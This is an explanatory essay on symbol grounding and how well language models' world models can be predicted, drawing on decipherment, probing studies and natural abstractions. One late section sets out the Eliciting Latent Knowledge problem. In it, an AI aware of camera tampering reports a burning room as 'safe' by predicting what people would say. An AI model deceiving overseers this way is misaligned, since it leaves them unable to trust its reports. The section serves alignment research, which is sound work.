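*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes two versions of the task of learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. In the first, the learner already speaks another language. Harnad calls this difficult, because every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. In the second, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. He adds that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

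Harnad knew that codebreakers and scholars of ancient languages do something very like learning a second language from a dictionary written only in that language. He thought they succeed only because they already have a first language and experience of the world. The history of decipherment supports him. Champollion needed Coptic to get from sounds to meanings, and Ventris needed Greek. Scholars can pronounce much of Linear Elamite, but they understand little of it without a related language.

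Decipherment can't test the second version of Harnad's problem, because every decipherer already has a first language, as does the person in Bender's Thai library. Only a language model starts without one, which is the position Harnad thought hopeless.

His solution was to connect some words to the world through the senses and define the others in terms of them. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. This resembles decipherment, where a few names led to the values of dozens of signs.

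### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

The octopus can make small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages got that reply before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help. It has never seen a stick or a bear, and doesn't know what the words refer to.

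Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. They argue that the octopus can't learn this relation because it sees only the expressions, and that if its replies seem to make sense, it's because the islander supplies the meaning herself.

Readers can supply meaning that isn't there. A program "read" 88% of Raghavendra's invented emblems as Sanskrit, though they contained no Sanskrit. But this can't fully explain why people find chatbots useful. If someone who has never built a catapult follows a chatbot's instructions and the catapult works, the instructions must have contained information that the builder lacked.

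The bear example is also out of date. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice. That doesn't prove the octopus could, since it had only two people's messages to learn from and chatbots have learned from a vast number of texts. But Bender and Koller say the amount of text doesn't affect their argument. They expect a learner without meaning to need infinitely many memorised replies, because people keep having new things to say. This would be true if the learner could only memorise, but one that had learned how words combine could also answer messages it had never seen.

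Bender's later library example gives the reader ample text. Her prediction that the reader would learn nothing about the books' content may be too pessimistic, since the reader might be able to match them with English books, as mentioned earlier. But the reader would need to know English already, as Harnad would expect.

Bender and Koller also cite research showing that children learn language by interacting with people and paying attention to the same things those people do. For example, Dutch-speaking children who watched German television didn't learn German from it. This research is good evidence about how children learn a first language, but not about the limits of what text can teach. Decipherers have learned ancient languages without any speakers to talk to, although they too learned their first language from other people.

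### Two stricter tests

Bender and Koller proposed two other tests that depend less on how a reader interprets the model's output. In one, a model learns from a huge collection of Java programs, without seeing what any of them do when they run, and then has to give the output of a new program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

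They call both tests ridiculous, because the training data lacks what the model would need. But they accept that Java code contains tests written by programmers, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They think a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This condition seems too strict. A model that has to predict the number in `assert x == 3` will make fewer mistakes if it works out the value of *x*, even if no one has explained what an assertion is.

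Researchers have done something close to the photograph test. As the previous section described, they matched a language model with a vision model without using any paired examples, well enough to sort photographs into broad categories. Text therefore contains information about what words refer to. But counting jumping dogs requires a much finer match, and a separate program, not the language model, connected the words with the pictures.

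*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also uses evidence of this kind against the octopus argument. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Anders Søgaard, who had tested word translation without a dictionary, has used the match between structures to reply to Bender and Koller. The same paper notes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational links to the world can ground a representation. Søgaard's reply works best as a claim about what someone could discover, because a matching structure doesn't by itself make a word refer to one thing and not another, as Putnam's cats and cherries show.

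Bender and Koller acknowledged that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as systems trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their view that form isn't enough to learn meaning. Programs have reached this standard for single words in a few well-studied languages, such as French and Spanish, but not for many others. Bender and Koller also suggested that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The Welsh food web supports this, because a reader could match *siarc* with *shark* without knowing what either word refers to.

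### An encyclopaedia in Linear A

*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, which nobody can understand. Then someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which is enough to translate the language. The encyclopaedia becomes enormously informative, although the short text contains very little information about the world.

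A rough calculation suggests that an anchor may have to add little information compared with what the text already contains. Suppose the encyclopaedia has 40 million words and a vocabulary of 20,000, and each vocabulary word corresponds to exactly one of 20,000 English words. Specifying the correct pairing takes log₂(20,000!) bits, or about 257,000. If each word has five letters and each letter carries 1.5 bits, as in English, the encyclopaedia contains about 300 million bits, over a thousand times as much. The anchor could need to add even less than 257,000 bits, because patterns in the text would rule out most of the pairings.

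In Linear B, for example, a reader with a complete and correct grid needs only about 47 more bits to match the signs with syllables, which is the information in ten randomly chosen letters. Two place names and a few signs from Cyprus could supply a good part of that.

Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with random text that contains as many bits. A key could turn the random text into an encyclopaedia too, but the key would have to contain nearly all the facts. A short key works for the real encyclopaedia because its author already knew about the world and used words consistently to describe it. The same is true of most of the text that language models learn from.

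The key is short only for a reader who knows English. A bilingual text in Linear A and Etruscan might be just as long, but it would help very little. Ventris needed only a few bits to complete his grid, but he also needed to know Greek. The number of bits in an anchor therefore doesn't measure how much a reader must already know to use it.

### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from its referent. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having thought of every possible stamp, including ones made of glass or too small to see. Something is a postage stamp because of its role: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

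In their view, reference is just one part of a word's conceptual role, and some words don't need it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know other things about coconuts. The word *water* meant something to people before they knew that water was H₂O.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts helped to produce it, just as astronomers can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity helps to produce them. They also mention a mathematical result about dynamical systems. When several quantities affect one another, measuring just one of them over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct how the whole system behaves. This shows that a limited record can contain more information than it seems to, but it doesn't show that text does.

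Decipherers have often learned part of a word's meaning from its role in a text. Scholars inferred from its place before sums that *ku-ro* means something like "total". Readers of the Copiale book know that a "9" presides over the ceremony, but not which word the sign replaces. In both cases, the readers already understood the numerals or the German around the unknown word. These examples show that a role can give a word meaning when some of the signs around it already have meaning, which Harnad would also accept.

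Piantadosi and Hill also say that the right relationships let a person determine what a word refers to. The Etruscan *huth*, which could mean either four or six, shows that this takes enough relationships of the right kind. The sums in an Etruscan arithmetic book would probably show which number it means. A language model has learned from many arithmetic books, so swapping the meanings of *four* and *six* in its training text should be much harder.

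### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that language models' words may refer to things too. They imagine ants leaving a trail in the sand that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend, Luke, texts the same words after reading them in a very short article. The ants haven't said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something about Peano, even though it is false because it was the logician Kurt Gödel who proved this.

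Suppose Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use each word to refer to the right tree. A language model trained on an article Luke wrote might therefore also refer to Peano, if the model counts as part of that community. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual objections to including it unconvincing, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

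Suppose someone trained a small model on the religious formulas in Linear A and it produced a new one. On this theory, the words in the new formula might refer to the same gods or places as the scribes' words did, even though nobody today knows which. The theory may well be right about reference, but it doesn't help anyone decipher the script. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that they are asking whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller's main argument is about whether the model can learn what words refer to.

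Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make a similar argument about knowledge. People have stored what they know in texts for centuries, and readers can learn from these texts without direct contact with the things described, which is how most people know about ancient Persia. The encyclopaedia in Linear A also stores knowledge, but an English speaker can't get it out without the key. A learner therefore needs both a text that contains knowledge and a way to interpret it.

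In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. They consider reference the central one, and they think some language models have it because of how they were trained. After learning from text, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. If people prefer true answers, this process should favour internal states that correspond to facts. Some philosophers hold that a causal history of this kind can make a state refer to something. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model might be grounded without images or a body, and that neither would guarantee grounding.

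Human feedback is more like a check on a decipherment than an anchor for it. The people giving it can reject a wrong answer, just as a picture of a three-handled pot could have counted against Ventris's reading of the word next to it. But they make mistakes, and may prefer an answer that only sounds true. Training would then favour whatever internal states produce convincing answers.

Harnad replies that Coelho Mollo and Millière are talking about something other than grounding. For him, a word is directly grounded only if its user can recognise and handle what it refers to, and no history of feedback gives a text-only model this ability. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes a Turing test that uses only words from one that also requires a robot to act in the world. A system could pass the words-only test without being grounded in his sense. His standard for grounding is clear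 for a robot, but it may be too demanding for meaning, because most people can't recognise or handle a quark.

### How language models differ from decipherers

Decipherers usually have far less text than language models. With so little text, many readings will fit by chance, and even a good method may fail. So the failure to understand Linear A is weak evidence of how much a learner could get from a large library.

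Decipherers already have a first language, but a language model doesn't. This makes tests of unsupervised translation relevant, because programs that match two languages also start with no understanding of either.

Language models also don't have to translate what they learn. A decipherer has to explain an ancient text in a modern language, but a chatbot answers in the language its users already speak, so when it mentions a coconut, they know which fruit to look for. A model could therefore give useful advice about coconuts even if Harnad were right that the word was grounded only for its readers.

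Many current models learn from more than text. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière listed GPT-4 among models trained on images as well as text. Captioned images are a kind of parallel data, since each caption describes its picture. Developers also train models to write code that must pass tests and to use tools such as web search. If a program crashes or a search finds nothing, the model receives information that it didn't produce.

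Models trained on images or feedback as well as text have evidence about meaning that Bender and Koller ruled out in their thought experiments, so their argument about learning from form alone doesn't apply directly to these models. Bender and Koller accept that a learner with additional data could learn meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. The additional data also makes it harder to test whether a model can learn meaning from text alone, because if a current model correctly explains how to throw a coconut, its answer may depend on images or feedback too.

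### What text leaves out about the senses

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises 2025 comparisons of language models with two large collections of human word ratings. The models matched people closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less closely on sensory and motor features.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which seems to be an earlier version of the same research, compared learning from language alone with learning from language and vision. Language alone was enough for models to learn some features, such as emotion, but they learned sensation and movement poorly. The researchers suggest that more kinds of sensory input could bring models closer to people, though not necessarily in proportion to the amount added, so partial access to the senses might be enough.

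Text might still be able to convey such features. A model rating how strongly people experience something by touch is answering a question in words, and a complete written description of touch might provide the answer. But people seldom write down what every reader already knows from using their hands, so text is probably least informative about such ordinary experiences.

*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 language models on two psychology experiments originally done with people. Participants listed properties of concepts, including abstract ones, which some theories also connect to feelings and bodily experience. The models' answers differed consistently from people's in how they grounded abstract concepts. The researchers then looked inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and found features related to sensation and movement, internal states and social life. Models may therefore represent some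 of this information without using it the way people do.

A commenter whom Harnad quotes says that people blind from birth know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, and that language models are grounded in the same indirect way. Harnad agrees that blind people can learn about colour through language, but he argues that they understand the descriptions because they have direct experience of other things. Someone who has never seen red can still feel the heat of a fire and learn that people associate red with heat.

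A blind person learning about colour is therefore more like a scholar with a gap in a known language than like a language model. The comparison shows that people can learn a lot about something without perceiving it, but not that a learner could do without any perception at all. The text-only models mentioned earlier also learned roughly how colours relate to one another, without needing to know which colour a person sees when looking at a tomato.

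### What the positions predict

Some of these positions make predictions about what models can do, and others are mainly about what should count as meaning.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Symbols alone can't connect a learner to the world; a small grounded vocabulary can support the rest | A few matched examples do help to align text with images, but this isn't the ability to handle objects |
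| Bender and Koller | A learner with only form will fail a sensitive enough test | Text and photographs can be matched without pairs, but only coarsely |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Models can learn human-like relations between concepts from text | Good agreement on many features, weaker agreement on touch and movement |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words can refer even if the model can't identify their referents | Experiments can't easily test this, because it depends on the words' history |
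| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Feedback can ground a text-only model | Experiments could test whether feedback makes internal states track facts better, but not whether this is enough for meaning |

Harnad also predicted that programs without grounding would keep making absurd mistakes. His example was a program that seems to understand a scene but fails to infer that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He was writing about programs with hand-written rules, and chatbots now rarely make such mistakes. Their success counts against treating these mistakes as a sign of missing grounding, but not against his definition of grounding.

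Armstrong expected GPT models to stop improving at about human ability, partly because they could imitate people's writing without a grounded understanding of the world. AI systems have since surpassed that level in parts of mathematics. But their training included more than text, and mathematics requires less contact with the physical world than tasks such as building a catapult.

A fairer test would use a large model trained only on text and give it a camera, with no captions or other matched examples. If it could learn to count the jumping dogs, Bender and Koller's claim about form would be wrong for their own example. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the text might contain the information even if the model hadn't found a way to use it.

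## How well can a language model's world model be predicted?

A language model's world model is the structure inside it that mirrors what its training data describe, such as the order of the months or the streets of a city. Researchers might try to predict this structure from the training text alone, study one model to predict what another contains, or examine a model's internals to predict how it will behave in an untested case. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

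### Months in a circle

Researchers first found such structures by looking for them. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models were good at choosing legal moves, and Li's team could work out the current board position from the models' internals (recounted in Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). A year later Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from the internals of language models. Other researchers found that the months of the year form a circle inside the models.

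Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from counts of which words occur near each other. They measure the association between two words by approximately

log (*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the words occur close together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. Older programs such as word2vec learn embeddings from these associations alone. The argument for the months has four steps:

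1. The association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with March about as strongly as June goes with August.
2. In a table of these associations, each row is therefore the row above it moved along by one place.
3. The main patterns in any such table are waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once a year, and comes in two versions a quarter of a cycle apart, a sine and a cosine.
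4. The program uses the strongest patterns as coordinates. If association fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and a sine and a cosine together trace a circle.

A smaller example has four seasons. Suppose each season has an association of 5 with itself, 2 with the seasons next to it and 1 with the opposite season. The program would then give them these coordinates, along with a fourth that is 1.58 for every season:

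| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| *spring* | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| *summer* | 0 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| *autumn* | −1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| *winter* | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

If we multiply two rows column by column, including the fourth column, and add up the products, we get back the associations of 5, 2 and 1. The first two coordinates place the seasons at the corners of a square, in the right order. The third is a faster wave, which bends the square up and down.

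For months and years, association fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. The size of a wave in the circle of months is then proportional to √(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²*k*²)), where *σ* measures how slowly the association fades and *k* is π times the number of cycles per year. If *σ* is 1, the wave with two cycles is about half the size of the wave with one. Historical years form an open curve because they don't repeat. Places need two dimensions, so they form a bent map. Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns for 48 US states by assuming that association depends only on distance, and found similar patterns in language models.

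They also deleted every count of two months occurring together in Wikipedia. The embeddings still formed a circle with the months in order, because words such as *ski* and *beach* also go with particular times of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words such as *one* and *two* did not help. (The researchers left out May, which has other meanings.) Ventris's grid similarly linked signs that never occurred side by side, through the other signs that both replaced.

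The proofs cover only simple word embeddings. The match with large language models is experimental, and those models also use context to revise their representations. The theory also explains only the shape of the representations, not what the words refer to. If no month is special, the circle fits the calendar in 24 equally good ways, much as the circle of six colour words fitted the visible colours in 12. The symmetry that makes the circle predictable therefore also makes it impossible to tell which month is which. Real text breaks the symmetry, since *December* often appears near *Christmas*, but this helps only a reader who knows something about Christmas.

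### Directions without a map

Time and place are favourable cases because so many words depend on them. Vafa and colleagues tested a harder case, directions for trips through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each trip listed its start, its destination and a series of moves such as "north" and "southeast". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on slightly varied ones, and a third on random walks.

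All three models almost always chose a legal next turn. On new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

But a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a map. A version of Connect Four could have seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, with play continuing until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up in one but not the other.

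Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a driver with a correct map would accept the same continuations after both. On this test, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model scored 0.50. A map drawn from the random-walk model's directions had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above others. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much better.

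The shortest-route model also performed badly when it had to take detours. Its success rate fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still succeeded 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. The results were similar in Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games did not.

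### A second look at the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal state and concluded that its map was accurate after all. They could tell from that state which intersection the taxi had reached. They could also "teleport" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct last move in more than half of the attempts.

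The model made mistakes because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. Usually the pattern for the current intersection is by far the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination. This situation made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary trips and 5.4% in the test trips. A pattern for the wrong intersection can then take over, and the model may choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's location. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of test trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

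They also repeated the test with two routes to one intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's internal state showed the correct intersection after both routes. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the model was unreliable but wrong about the reason, because the failures came later, as the trips continued into unfamiliar conditions.

Their conclusion holds up better for the other two models. The table shows the share of intersections Beckmann and colleagues could identify with at least 90% accuracy on new trips, the share of streets they could recover at intersections they had not used for fitting, and the share of trips that succeeded despite frequent detours chosen to be as awkward as possible.

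| Training routes | Intersections | Streets | Trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The first column may understate what the shortest-route model represents, since Vafa and colleagues used a different method and identified its current intersection 91% of the time. But the other columns also show a large contrast, probably because predicting shortest routes requires little knowledge of where the other turns lead. To predict a model's map, we therefore need to know both the city and the routes the model learned from.

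### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict simulated orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

The model's predictions were nearly perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. The correct formula is Newton's law, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. They instead got a different strange formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). With a program that started from the true masses, positions and velocities,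 they got Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 sections and given each section its own token. The model had to learn from scratch which sections were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the training data so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes.

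The new models predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could use. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the models' internals, with 1 meaning perfect accuracy.

| Positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but a model given only two has to work out how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force. The ellipse model was more accurate over long periods, so selecting for that accuracy would have favored the less Newtonian model.

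A new situation could distinguish the two. If a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer shows where it will go, but gravity still acts on it in the same way. Liu and colleagues expect a model based on forces to handle such cases better, though they don't test this. Their problem was easier than the original one because they kept the sun's mass fixed. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and a model could represent it without learning how mass affects it.

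A language model that predicts well could have any of several world models, for the same reason that some inscriptions have several possible readings. The candidates all fit the available evidence and differ only in cases it doesn't include. More orbits of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, just as more dice of the same kind wouldn't settle the Etruscan case.

### From one model to another

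Models trained on similar data tend to agree on which things are alike, so one language model is a fair guide to the broad arrangement of concepts in another. *Beyond Language* (2026) compares the average representations of 18 concepts in different models, using a score on which 1 means that the relations between concepts are the same. Two sizes of the Qwen model scored above 0.93, and the unrelated GPT-2 and Llama scored above 0.77.

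The taxi and orbit models show how wrong such a prediction can be. Taxi models trained on different routes through the same streets had very different maps. The two orbit models differed mainly in how much of the past they could use, but one represented forces and the other represented ellipses. Someone who had studied one closely would have predicted the other poorly. These were small models trained on a single task, and large language models are more likely to be similar because they learn from much the same text. But it is still risky to assume that two language models represent a mechanism in the same way because they represent the same things as similar.

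### Reading a model's internals

A researcher who studies a model's internal state has much the same task as a decipherer, because the state is a long list of numbers with nothing to show what they stand for.

Researchers often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the model's internal state. To train one to predict the taxi's position, they need many internal states labelled with the correct intersection, and these labels are the anchor. Researchers can also look for recurring patterns, or features, without labels, but they usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. If a feature responds to sentences about snow, skiing and Christmas, they might call it "winter". Scholars of Etruscan used a similar method when they inferred the meaning of *turce*, "gave", from the objects that carried the word. Both interpretations depend on a person who already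 understands the context.

This means researchers mostly find what they look for. Liu and colleagues could test for ellipses and forces because Kepler and Newton had already described them. If a model had used some third quantity that no physicist had thought of, both probes might have worked moderately well, and nobody would have had a label for the quantity the model used.

More than one reading can also fit. A probe might recover an Othello board as black and white pieces, or as the current player's pieces and the opponent's. The two descriptions contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, but Vafa and colleagues note that standard probes give different results for them. They add that when several descriptions of the world can be read from a model, probes can't show which one the model uses. One of Raghavendra's invented collections of emblems could be read in three languages,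 so a successful reading is weak evidence unless other readings fail.

Researchers test probes on cases left out of their training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) used 18 sets of 80 word pairs, with each set translating words from one language into another. Probes trained on half of each set, using the internals of Google's Gemma 4, were right about the other half 94.4% of the time on average. *Beyond Language* set a harder test by leaving out half of its concepts. The part of the model it identified from the remaining concepts still allowed a probe to recognise the new ones 29% to 43% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The method worked on new concepts, but much less accurately than results on new examples of familiar concepts would suggest.

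Neither test shows how a model will behave. To find out, it helps to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. A decipherer can't do this because the scribes are dead. Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern that represented the direction of the taxi's destination. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi's path over the next 12 moves typically came within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed the pattern, the taxi kept making legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

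A correct reading of the present state still isn't enough to predict what comes next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied AI agents that control simulated devices, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. They call a world model faithful if the agent's internal state preserves all the information about the real one and

predicted change of the internal state = internal state after the real change

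In one demonstration, the researchers gave a program the exact position and speed of the cart and pole but added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. A probe could still read the current state perfectly, but the program did worse at its task as the errors grew. An agent could also succeed despite poor predictions. For an agent trained on 30 tasks, the researchers found no correlation between its performance on a task and how accurately it predicted the consequences of its actions. They suggest that other parts of such agents make up for the errors. These weren't language models, but a researcher who used only probes on a language model could likewise take a readable state as evidence of accurate prediction.

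### Natural abstractions

So far, people have supplied the concepts. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that many different minds would arrive at roughly the same ones without help. His hypothesis has three parts:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the machine is affected only by the angle it has turned through.
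- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the third claim under certain conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two sets of observations, but explain them with different hidden quantities. Alice can be sure that her quantity is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, if it meets two conditions:

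1. **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the quantity, neither set of observations gives her any further information about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** Either set alone is enough to work out the quantity.

Their example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so Alice can measure it in either part. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one part by observing the motion in the other.

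The theorem holds because Bob's quantity must also explain everything the two parts have in common. Each part reveals the temperature, so Bob's quantity must contain it, perhaps in a form that looks nothing like Alice's. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly true. Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee, because Bob could use a complete record of one part as his hidden quantity.

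The orbit models fit this quite well. If the sun's mass is fixed, you can compute the full description of an orbit, including its timing, from either an early stretch or a late one, and that description explains everything the two stretches share. By the theorem, a model that tracks a planet's position and velocity must contain the same information as this description. Newton also showed this when he derived ellipses from his laws. But this doesn't make the two models interchangeable, because the theorem doesn't determine what either would predict after the spacecraft fires its engine.

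Many things have no natural summary of this kind. For example, two witnesses who answer yes or no might agree four times out of five. Their answers are related, but no fact can be determined with certainty from either answer alone, except trivial facts that are true whatever they say. Alice and Bob could then explain the agreement differently, and neither could be sure of translating the other's explanation exactly.

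Some replies to Wentworth's original post raise good objections. One commenter expects "tree" to be natural but not "justice", which depends on human instincts and history. Another describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of their position by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it sometimes didn't exist. Both groups knew about islands, stars and boats, but each organised that knowledge in a way the other found very hard to follow.

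Wentworth replied that different people may need different concepts. People on a tropical island, for example, have no use for "snow". He claims that natural concepts are well separated, so two people who both have one do not have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how a person can learn a new word from a few examples. It would also help a decipherer, who rarely has more than a few examples of anything. The navigators are a harder case for his claim, because their difficulty was recognising which concept the other side was using.

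### A model that predicts better than we do

Even if a model contains the right concepts, someone has to find them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show after various actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras and make everything look fine. The AI may internally represent the tampering, since this helps it predict the image, but the people watching see only a reassuring picture. The problem is to train the AI to report what it represents about events the cameras don't show. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

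Suppose people train a "reporter", a program that answers questions using the AI's internal state, on cases where they can check the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

| Case | Reporter that translates the AI's state | Reporter that predicts what people would say |
|---|---|---|
| The room is safe, and the camera works | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The room is on fire, and the camera works | "On fire" | "On fire" |
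| The room is on fire, and the camera shows an old picture | "On fire" | "Safe" |

If people can't detect cases in the third row, the training data can include only the first two rows. The data therefore can't identify the reporter, and more data of the same kind won't help. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers whether some other property might distinguish the honest translator from a program that predicts people's answers. For example, the predictor should be easy to adapt to predict other things about people. ARC objects that someone could always write a scrambled version that isn't. If predicting people is much simpler than translating the AI's state, the scrambled version might still be simpler than the honest translator, so a preference for simple programs wouldn't solve the problem either.

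Natural abstractions would help if a fire left traces in many places that both people and the AI could observe. But Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies only where Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it doesn't cover the AI that concerns Christiano and colleagues, which predicts things people can't. Decipherers usually haven't had this problem. Ventris didn't know what the tablets said, but the scribes were writing about sheep, pots and wheels, which he had words for.

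### Which concepts are likely to match?

The evidence favours Wentworth's hypothesis most clearly for time, place and ordinary physical things. Researchers can predict the circle of months from text, and they find it in models of very different sizes. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compared how a translation model represents 101 basic concepts in different languages. The average similarity between languages was 0.77 for concrete nouns for people and 0.72 for natural phenomena, but 0.45 for pronouns and words such as *this* and *here*. People may share some of this structure too. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that brains and language models both represent meaning in a way that depends only partly on the language, and suggests that this is partly because people in different cultures deal with similar surroundings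 and families.

A language model can learn a faithful model of a small world with fixed rules, such as a street map or a board game, but this depends on what the training data cover. The random-walk model is good evidence that ordinary next-token prediction can produce such a world model. The worry about translation is more serious for the mechanisms behind events. A model can predict orbits without representing force, and a researcher who expected to find Newton's law would misread the model.

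We have little direct evidence about concepts such as fairness or harm, which matter most to people who want to control AI systems. Language models learn how people use these words from an enormous amount of text, so their concepts may be close to ours in familiar cases. A match would only weakly support the idea that such concepts are natural, because the models learned them from people. A better test would need a model that had learned about the world without human text or labels, and a way to check its concepts without assuming they matched ours.
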